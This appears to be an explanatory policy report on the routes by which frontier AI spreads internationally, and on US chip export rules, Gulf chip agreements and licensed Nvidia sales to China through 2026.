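# Licensed, commercial and open routes for spreading frontier AI across borders

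## What is being spread, and the three ways of spreading it

Frontier AI models, those at or near the highest capability available at a given time, come almost entirely from the United States and China, and other countries import them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which all fifty of the top-ranked general-purpose models are from these two countries. They also control about ninety per cent of the computing power used to build and run such models.

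A ministry in Jakarta or a bank in Nairobi can import frontier AI in three ways. The policy literature calls the spread of a technology "diffusion". Under security-filtered diffusion, a government decides which foreign buyers may receive chips or models, and on what conditions. Under market diffusion, companies supply any lawful buyer who pays. Under open diffusion, a developer publishes the model online, and anyone can download, run and change it without approval. The choice matters to suppliers, who worry about arming rivals and losing sales, and at least as much to importers, who have to plan around what a supplier might later take away.

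### What a country needs

To be useful, a model needs chips to run on, a building with power and cooling for the chips, software that turns its output into something people can use, and people who can set all this up. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of about 9,700 organisations, drawn from more than 13,000 public documents. It places chip designers and manufacturers such as Nvidia and TSMC far upstream, followed by the cloud companies that rent out computing capacity, the model developers and the firms that build applications. It also includes data suppliers and investors, who matter more for making a model than for using one.

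For anyone who wants to steer the spread of AI or fears being cut off from it, the important feature of each layer is how much control the supplier keeps after delivery.

| Layer | Can the recipient copy it? | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Can the supplier monitor it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | Not after delivery, though it can stop later shipments | Poorly |
| Data centres | Yes, with money, power and chips | Only where the recipient rents | The building, yes; its owners and users, much less |
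| Hosted models | No | Yes, within days | Yes |
| Downloaded models | Yes, at almost no cost | No | No |
| Applications | Often | Yes, if they depend on a hosted model | Partly, through that model |
| Skilled people | Slowly, by training others | Hardly | Hardly |

Very few companies can run the factories that make advanced chips, so governments have relied on controlling this layer most. US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. A government cannot recall a chip once it has allowed its export, but it can attach duties to the chip's later use. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under a US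 rule of November 2026, a licence requirement can apply to a chip whose use changes long after export, even if its present holder took no part in the original sale. Enforcing that requirement still depends on someone finding out that the use has changed.

It can be hard to tell who owns the chips in a data centre. *DayOne Nusajaya*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, describes a campus in Johor, Malaysia. Epoch estimates that the site holds the equivalent of 584,000 H100 chips, with 473 megawatts of power to run them, based on satellite and drone imagery, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment. The entry lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

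Models come in two forms, weights and hosted services, with nearly opposite properties. Weights are the very long list of numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model. A hosted model stays on the provider's computers and customers send it requests over the internet, so the provider can watch what they do and shut them out. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, a leading American developer, to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most capable models. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations calls this the first time that a frontier model itself, and not the underlying chips, became a controlled item. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses that used them through the big cloud platforms lost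 access at the same moment, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic as the supplier and the platforms could not prevent the shutdown. Any application built on a hosted model can likewise stop working if the provider withdraws the model.

Nobody can do the same to a downloaded model. Copies circulate freely, and users can train the developer's safeguards out of them.

Skilled people do not fit this classification well. Engineers cannot be copied, but they teach, publish and emigrate. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes and tried to keep it in the country, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the movement of AI talent to weaken controls in a similar way.

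### Who decides?

One question separates the three routes: who decides that a given buyer gets access?

On the security-filtered route, a government decides who can receive the technology, usually through export licences. An export licence is official permission to send a controlled item to a given destination, user or use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It can judge buyers one at a time or sort whole countries into classes. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries this way, but BIS never enforced it.

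Recent American documents use "SI" because President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The legal definition has not changed, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, and some agencies still mix the two terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) therefore concerns the AI chips and servers already on sale, not a hypothetical superhuman machine.

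On the market route, the seller chooses the buyers, though the state may promote or finance the sale. American policy, for example, favours full-stack packages, which bundle chips, data systems, models, security and applications into one product.

On the open route, the developer makes a single decision for everyone, including allies and criminals, by publishing the weights. Nobody approves individual recipients, and the decision cannot be reversed.

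A country shut out of one route often cannot take another. Open diffusion is possible only for models and other software, because chips cannot be downloaded. A downloaded model still needs compute, the processing power of AI chips. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model takes 35 chips, and serving a whole ministry would take many more. A country that has the weights but no chips must buy chips, perhaps under licence, or rent someone else's.

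Most importers will therefore mix routes, for example by running a downloaded Chinese model on licensed American chips. Suppliers mix them too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when developers should hold models back, observes that the United States and China both combine diffusion with control but intervene at different points in the chain. The US government's AI Action Plan supports open-weight models and full-stack exports to allies, but it also calls for stronger enforcement of controls on compute. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations sees a tension between Washington's promotion of open models and its restriction of the most advanced closed ones. That tension is milder than it looks as long as importers can't get enough chips outside Washington's control to run downloaded models at scale.

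### Control, diffusion and leverage

An older scheme, which Winter-Levy wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in late 2024, divides the subject differently, into three strategies open to the United States. It draws on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and officials.

A strategy of control limits cutting-edge AI to the United States, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, treaty allies such as Japan and the Netherlands, and perhaps some other advanced democracies. It excludes India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. It requires licences for chips, large computing clusters and model weights, and limits what Americans may do for foreign AI projects. Supporters tend to expect dramatic advances within a few years, which would make even a short lead very valuable. They also fear that a host government with physical access to a data centre could steal the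 weights inside it or seize the building.

A diffusion strategy aims to establish American technology abroad before Chinese firms establish theirs. Winter-Levy found support for it among technology companies and investors, and among analysts who think AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. These supporters argue that cloud and software markets favor the first to arrive because switching is costly for customers. They also argue that export controls drive those customers to competitors, as American controls on commercial satellites may have done.

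Under a strategy of leverage, Washington trades access for concessions. Some advocates would ask only for AI security measures, such as incident reports, protection of weights against theft and checks on the customers of new data centres. Others would ask for distance from the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, votes at the United Nations or military basing rights. But Washington may misjudge how much the other side values its chips, and bargaining takes time. Microsoft complained repeatedly about the long wait for licences for its partnership with G42, the UAE's leading technology company, even after G42 had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment.

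Control and leverage are both forms of security-filtered diffusion, because under both a government judges the buyer. Under leverage, a buyer outside the trusted group can still gain access by making policy concessions, whereas a strict strategy of control would refuse it whatever it offered.

Diffusion includes both selling and publishing, which are better treated separately. In 2024 it made sense to group chipmakers who wanted foreign customers with developers who wanted to give models away, because both opposed export controls. But free weights take customers from companies that charge for hosted models, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe this pressure on American developers. A company that sells a hosted model can also raise the price or close a buyer's account, which it can't do to someone running downloaded weights.

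Winter-Levy calls the three groupings crude and stylised, and notes that someone may want controls on chips but not on software. The groupings also describe only American options. Asking who decides works just as well for a Chinese supplier and doesn't require guessing at motives.

### Three hard cases

Some transactions do not fit neatly under any of these headings. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. US rules barred the export of these chips to China. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, would own the chips, and ByteDance would use them remotely without importing anything. Nvidia's spokesman said that the rules permitted such clouds "by design".

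Aolani chose its customer at that point, so this was market diffusion, odd as that looks when selling the same chips to the same company in its home country was banned. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence where chips in a foreign data centre supply significant compute to a company with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. Even if each B200 is scored no higher than the older H100, the planned cluster comes to about 576 million TPP, or 48 times the threshold. This kind of arrangement therefore moved from the market route to the security-filtered one while the chips stayed in place, because the classification depends on the transaction and the rules in force at the time, not on the hardware.

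When a developer closes its hosted model to certain countries on its own initiative, the case still belongs under market diffusion, because companies may generally choose their customers and a disappointed buyer can look for another seller. It doesn't fit the definition literally, since the seller is turning away lawful buyers who can pay, but no government has made the decision either. A workable test is whether the developer could reopen access without asking anyone's permission. This is becoming less clear. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that leading developers besides Anthropic have accepted government approval rights over the customers for their most advanced systems. Where that is so, the government decides even if the company issues the refusal, and the buyer may never learn who made the decision.

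The last case is an open model sold as a paid cloud service. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July at the latest. K3 was an ordinary hosted model until the weights came out. Afterwards, the weights spread by open diffusion, while any paid service built on them spreads by market diffusion, and the customer pays for compute and convenience. If the host closes the account, the customer can take the same model to another host, which is a much stronger position than depending on a closed model. This assumes that another host exists and has spare chips. Those chips may themselves have come under licence, so one subscription can involve all three routes.

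### Available, used, or built at home

People who claim that one route spreads AI further than another often mean different things by "spread". They may mean availability (whether someone in the country could obtain the model or the chips), use (how much firms, hospitals and ministries work with AI), or the ability to build a competitive model of one's own.

Much of the American dispute is about which of these matters. Winter-Levy cites the scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who argue that general-purpose technologies have affected the balance of power in ways that were "broad, delayed, and shaped by indirect productivity spillovers". If they are right, a country gains most by using AI across its economy, and who had the best model first matters little. Supporters of control care more about the first and best systems, because they expect a sudden jump in what those systems can do.

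Publishing a model makes it available everywhere in a day, but using it takes compute and trained staff, and may lag by years. Building one costs even more. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips, the working unit at the frontier in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of power. They conclude that small and middle powers can gain control over running models but cannot train them at the leaders' pace.

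A figure for one kind of spread can therefore be badly misleading about another. In a count of chips by country, Malaysia's total would include all 36,000 chips in the cluster Aolani planned to locate there, even though they were meant for ByteDance's research and development.

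## How governments license AI chips

An American company with a foreign order for AI servers must work out whether the chips are powerful enough to fall under export control, whether the destination, customer or intended use requires a licence, and, if so, how BIS will judge the application. Since January 2025 BIS has issued two rules that take very different approaches to these questions. The AI Diffusion Rule would have rationed chips to most of the world. The interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets particular customers and countries and leaves most others alone.

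### From order to delivery

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, kept two existing tests for chips. A chip falls into the most tightly controlled category if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a designer could escape control by splitting one large processor into several small ones. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, more than three times the first threshold.

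Most such chips are made in Taiwan, but US law still covers them. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad is subject to US export controls if its makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. The AI Diffusion Rule extended this coverage to advanced chips bound for any country. The 2026 rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but, as Morrison Foerster notes, kept this extension.

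Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on the destination and the customer. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important one here is Country Group D:5, which contains the countries under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than twenty of them, including China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan. BIS treats Macau the same way. Since October 2023, a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these places has needed a licence for advanced chips wherever it takes delivery, even if it buys through a foreign subsidiary. BIS can also require a licence for a particular use, whatever the country.

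Officials then assess each application under a review policy. Under a presumption of approval they need a reason to refuse, under a presumption of denial the applicant has to overcome an expected refusal, and case-by-case review starts from neither position. A change of policy can matter more than any threshold. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for China and Macau with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, including Nvidia's H200, provided that the applicant meets certain conditions. Officials might now approve H200 sales to China that they would previously have expected to refuse, even though the chip's performance had not changed and China was still under embargo.

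The buyer still has duties after delivery. If it resells the chips, even to a company in the same city, that transfer can need its own licence. Exporters have to keep their records for five years.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before the Biden administration left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. Earlier controls had aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from hostile armies and intelligence services. BIS now also wanted to stop very large numbers, enough to train a frontier model, from accumulating in places where someone might steal the chips or the finished model. It therefore required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that sorted countries into three tiers.

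Eighteen foreign destinations made up the top tier: ten EU members, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, along with Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS chose them because their governments had taken measures against diversion (the passing of controlled chips to users or countries without a licence) and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served the security interests of the United States and its allies. A company there could buy chips without a licence if it certified that it would not pass them to outsiders, or rent them to outsiders for training the most powerful models. Its ultimate parent had to be in the top tier too, so the German subsidiary of an Indian group did not qualify.

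Nothing changed for the embargoed countries. All other countries were in the middle tier, including the other seventeen EU members, Switzerland, Israel, India, Brazil, Singapore, the Gulf states and most of Africa.

Each middle-tier country could receive chips totalling up to 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. BIS would presume approval until licences for a country reached its cap, then refuse all further applications. Every application had to include a firm purchase order, and licences would generally lapse after one year instead of the usual four, which made it hard for a company to reserve a share it did not need. If a country's government gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips, BIS could raise that country's cap to up to double, or 100,000 H100s. Because the cap was measured in TPP, a chip with twice the processing performance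 of another would have used up twice as much of it.

Each small buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and outside the cap. The exporter had to ship directly rather than through a distributor, obtain a signed statement that the buyer was still within its yearly limit, and send BIS a copy within thirty days.

Anyone who wanted far more chips could apply to become an approved data-centre operator, or "validated end user". A company from the top tier could get universal status, a single approval to build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. In return, it could put no more than 25 per cent of its computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside it, and an American company had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud provider with the equivalent of a million H100s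 could have put up to 70,000 of them in India, and up to 250,000 across the whole middle tier.

Companies from the middle tier could apply for national status if their government had an arrangement with Washington. The limit for each company in each country rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) at the start of 2025 to 5.064 billion (about 320,000) in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep the companies roughly twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models. One country could have several such companies, and their chips did not count against the national cap. The cap of 50,000 chips therefore applied to ordinary licensed buyers, and a country whose companies qualified could have hosted many times more.

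Operators with either status had to meet strict security conditions. Their data centres had to meet the standard that US agencies set for cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. The server area could not have windows. Each data centre needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system that brought a response within fifteen minutes. Operators also had to prepare for attempts to seize the chips, vet staff for links to the governments of embargoed countries, prevent the chips from being used for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and report the number of chips at each site twice a year. BIS could withdraw approval from any operator that failed to comply.

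Some conditions addressed slow theft of a model's weights over the network. Operators had to work out how fast each connection needed to send data out and cap it at that rate. If that rate was high enough to copy out the weights within six months, the connection could offer only a narrow, carefully checked interface. For a terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, a small fraction of what an ordinary home connection can carry.

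The rule also required companies to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of any unpublished model whose training took 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations or more. BIS would presume denial outside the top tier. It used the number of training operations as a stand-in for a model's ability, and chose 10^26 because weaker models were already stored all over the world, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. Companies from the top tier could keep the controlled weights in any country not under embargo, as long as the building met the main security conditions.

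BIS exempted published models. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best published one, because a spy would have no reason to steal a model weaker than one available to download. Each stronger open release would therefore have automatically narrowed the control. BIS did not restrict use over the internet either, so a bank in Nairobi could have kept sending requests to the newest American model. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models restricted that kind of access.

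### The argument over tiers

BIS argued for worldwide controls mainly because companies were getting around narrower ones. It cited credible public reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in various countries where no licence was needed. If BIS adds those countries to a list, companies can open subsidiaries elsewhere. A worldwide requirement removes that option and also lets officials know where the chips are.

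The tiers also helped some buyers, because the AI Diffusion Rule published quantities for three years, whereas a company applying for an ordinary licence has to wait for an official's judgement, as Microsoft did over its partnership with G42. BIS also intended the caps to encourage better security, since a company has little reason to pay for guards, audits and staff vetting if it can buy as many chips as it likes without them. By keeping the largest clusters and the newest weights in a few places at first, BIS hoped to learn what each generation of models could do before those models spread further.

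The chip industry disliked nearly all of this. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), which represents American chipmakers, complained that officials had drawn up the rule without formally consulting the industry and sent it for publication in the administration's final days. SIA called the approach "poorly calibrated" and rejected BIS's claim that the controls touched only the starkest risks at the frontier. Its members sell the chips and had every reason to object, but the rule's thresholds support its last point. A telephone company in Warsaw that wanted 2,000 H100s to run customer-service software would have exceeded the small-order limit and needed both a licence and a share of Poland's cap. Its cluster would have been one-twentieth the size BIS was ready to allow a national operator at the start of 2025.

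Morrison Foerster also mention protests from American partners and allies, which are easy to understand. Every middle-tier country had the same cap of 50,000 chips, which allowed one chip for every 28,000 people in India, with a population of about 1.4 billion, and one for every eight in Iceland, with about 400,000. The boundary between tiers ran through the EU's single market, so a Spanish company could buy freely while a Portuguese one had to wait for a licence. National operators depended on an arrangement that either government could cancel. How much an American provider could build in a country such as Indonesia depended on how much it had already built in the United States.

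The caps look even smaller beside what companies have built since. Epoch AI's estimate for the DayOne campus in Johor alone is 584,000 H100 equivalents, nearly twelve times the basic cap for all of Malaysia and more than twice what one national operator could have held there at the end of 2026. People who worry about lost sales can cite the campus as business the rule would have blocked, but Epoch does not know who owns the chips, so the campus can also be used to support concerns about diversion.

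On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the agency said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with other countries. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, still promised to share the technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. The Biden administration had stated a similar goal, so the two administrations disagreed mostly about the method.

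BIS did not issue a new rule at first. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists what it issued instead, including a policy statement on chips used to train AI models and advice to industry on preventing diversion. The announcement did not repeal the old rule, so the tiers stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months. According to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure during that time whether the parts of the rule that restated older BIS guidance still applied.

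### The rule of November 2026

The 2026 rule mainly concerns renting computing power. BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That advice allowed arrangements like ByteDance's in Malaysia.

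The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tied the new requirement to the movement and use of the hardware rather than reversing that advice outright. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives companies from embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. "Knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects data centres, chip factories and exporters to find out who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The requirement also covers chips built into foreign machines. American rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster report that this exemption does not apply here.

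The threshold is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. Suppose a data centre in Johor rents 600 H100s, or 9.48 million TPP, to a company from Shenzhen. This is under the threshold. The company then rents another 200 at a sister site in Singapore, bringing the total to 12.64 million. The operator is over the threshold if the two sites are "linked", meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system. If the sites are separate, each is counted alone and both stay under the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider keeping the machines that serve customers from embargoed countries separate from the rest.

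Frontier training takes far more than 760 chips. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule began to control a model. But they could hold about twenty copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. BIS says it is worried about companies running advanced models as well as training them, and the 760-chip threshold makes more sense as a control on running them.

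Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a customer, are exempt. BIS does not think they pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer or social media company may therefore rent as many chips as it likes for recommendations. The exemption spares a good deal of harmless business, but it makes checking harder because the same chips can also train a language model. An operator that doesn't look at its customers' work may have to rely on what they say they are doing.

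Officials will review applications for remote access case by case. When the use of chips changes after delivery, the data centre's owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer must apply.

A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A Malaysian data-centre company therefore needs a licence for chips that Microsoft could bring into Malaysia without one. The risk of diversion may well be lower with Microsoft, but the exemption also gives American cloud providers an advantage over local competitors in five large or fast-growing markets.

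The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS has warned that governments which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, a lower standing in the export control system, or bans on individual companies. Older licence requirements again apply to a wider set of countries, including the Gulf states, some of which have negotiated chip sales directly with Washington.

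BIS tightened the rules for chip factories at the same time. A factory or packaging company that handles an advanced processor must presume the processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless BIS has approved its designer. Designers from restricted countries now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption. Without these rules, a company that could not buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and have a factory in a third country make them.

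The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will enforce the rule, but it says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and that the Treasury helped write the text. Johnson reports that the 132-page rule took effect on publication, with no chance for the public to comment beforehand. Data centres that were already serving embargoed-country companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that fail to do so may "face future export restrictions". Comments close on 19 January, so operators will probably have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the threshold. They also have to decide how much to admit about earlier rentals, because applying means telling BIS about them, and Morrison Foerster consider some of BIS's assertions about their legal status contestable.

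### Rationing and targeting compared

The main limits in the two rules convert into H100s as follows.

| Limit | Million TPP | H100s, roughly | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026: computing power for embargoed-country companies, per data centre or linked group | 12 | 760 | Licence, judged case by case |
| 2025: small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | Licence, counted against the country cap |
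| 2025: basic country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 | Refusal |
| 2025: country cap with full government assurances | 1,580 | 100,000 | Refusal |
| 2025: national operator, per company and country, in 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | Not covered by the operator's approval |

The 2025 rule's basic country cap is about 66 times the 2026 threshold, but the two limits count different things, so the larger number does not make the 2025 rule more generous. The cap counted a country's licensed chips whatever their use, while the threshold counts only computing power that serves companies from embargoed countries. A Polish or Swiss company with no such customers was subject to a national ration under the 2025 rule and can now import as many H100s as it can pay for. Chinese customers, however, now face stricter rules. The 2025 conditions let approved operators rent out chips for running models, as long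 as the users did not include military or intelligence bodies from embargoed countries. Renting to an ordinary Chinese company for that purpose now needs a licence above 760 chips.

ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia shows how the 2025 and 2026 rules differ. Counted as H100s, its 36,000 chips would have used 72 per cent of Malaysia's basic cap. The 2025 rule would have made the cluster hard to build for almost any customer. Under the 2026 rule, the owner needs a licence to bring the chips into Malaysia, and a second question is whether ByteDance wants them for recommendations or for developing models.

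To enforce a cap, BIS mainly has to count the chips it has licensed. It will refuse many honest buyers, and it needs no evidence against them to do so. Targeted controls spare most of those buyers but depend on facts that are much harder to establish, such as who ultimately owns a customer, what is running on rented chips and whether two data centres are really separate. The headquarters test applies in every country, which partly addresses BIS's earlier concern about subsidiaries that move, but it works only if somebody discovers the parent company. If concealed ownership is rare, the 2025 caps would have blocked many honest buyers for little extra security. If it is common, a determined buyer can evade targeted controls by using a front company that passes inspection in a country that is not on the list.

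## Chip sales settled between governments

Licence rules apply to any company that fits their terms. Since 2024 the US government has also settled access to chips country by country, asking in return for investment, reduced ties to Chinese suppliers, or a share of the sales revenue. These deals both spread chips subject to security checks and promote sales, and the officials who judge the risk often also announce the size of the order.

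### The Gulf deals

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and take a seat on its board, while G42 would run its services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments, in addition to G42's reported break with Huawei and its Chinese investments. The American side provided the money in this deal, whereas the Gulf states promised it in later ones. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's TPP, so together they equal about 26,000 H100s.

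The next agreement was far larger. In May 2025, during President Trump's tour of the Gulf, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. G42 would lead a consortium with American partners. One gigawatt would run about 1.2 million H100 equivalents at the chip-to-power ratio Epoch AI estimates for the DayOne campus in Johor. In return, the UAE promised to match the project with investment in American AI infrastructure.

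Saudi Arabia made its own agreement on the same tour and pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States, a figure it raised to almost $1 trillion that November. The kingdom's main chip buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. Six months after the tour, the Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most powerful product, subject to security and reporting requirements.

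The UAE then won better terms. In February 2026 the United States and Israel began strikes on Iran, which Washington calls Operation Epic Fury, and the UAE supported them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives that support as one reason for the new terms, which began on 10 July. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can receive advanced chips without a licence. So can G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, which are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The rule sets no limit on quantity.

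However, every end user of a shipment must be on the approved list, as must the company that takes delivery. The government's approval does not extend to state-owned corporations or contractors. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has thirty days to decide. Approval for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it, and they will have to apply again if they have not become American companies by then. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes a plan to make American investors the main owners of G42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, currently controls the company.

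BIS also moved the UAE into a group made up mostly of NATO members and other allies. According to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026), the UAE is the only member that does not belong to the multilateral regimes through which governments coordinate export controls. Saudi Arabia and Israel are not in the group.

Qatar waited longest for a chip agreement, getting one on 23 November 2026 after agreeing an economic partnership with Trump in May 2025 that was nominally worth at least $1.2 trillion. Under the terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), Washington will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar run by American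 companies. The conditions cover physical security, remote access and identity checks on customers, and BIS will monitor compliance. Qatar joined a critical minerals framework with Washington at the same time, as Fitzgerald reported in *US deepens Gulf partnerships with Qatar critical minerals framework* (2026).

Even if none of the chips were stronger than an H100, 300,000 would be six times the basic cap that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for Qatar, and about one chip for every ten of the country's three million people. The announcement states the allowance in chips, not total processing performance (TPP). If the agreement does the same, the computing power Qatar can buy grows with each new generation of hardware, which gives it a reason to save part of its order for 2028.

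All these numbers are ceilings or building plans, and much less is known about deliveries. Qatar's agreement is only weeks old. Microsoft's count from 2025 is one of the few firm figures for licensed chips actually in the Gulf. The investments are no easier to trace. In July 2026 BIS could report only that the UAE had "reaffirmed its commitment" to matching investment.

### Selling to China

China is the extreme case, because the buyer is the rival the controls are meant to hold back. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of about 2,400, well under the 4,800 threshold. In April 2025 the US government told the company it needed a licence anyway, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August it asked for 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China in return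 for allowing them.

By then Beijing had its own doubts. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over an alleged back door in the chips, which the company denied, and officials discouraged Chinese firms from buying them. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, less than a thousandth of its revenue for the period.

The US government then offered a much better chip, the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. After a summit with Xi Jinping in late 2025, Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy it, and the licensing change followed in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists what an exporter has to certify. Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Total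 shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what American customers have received. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment on US soil.

These rules also let the US government collect a payment. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the January policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip bound for Shenzhen has to pass through the United States first and incurs a 25 per cent import tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which had made the 15 per cent arrangement for the H20 legally doubtful, but a tariff on imports avoids that objection.

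Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then held up the imports. When Beijing first loosened its block, ByteDance and Tencent took deliveries, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. About 600,000 H200s were there in early November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That stockpile's raw processing performance is about equal to Epoch AI's estimate for the whole DayOne campus.

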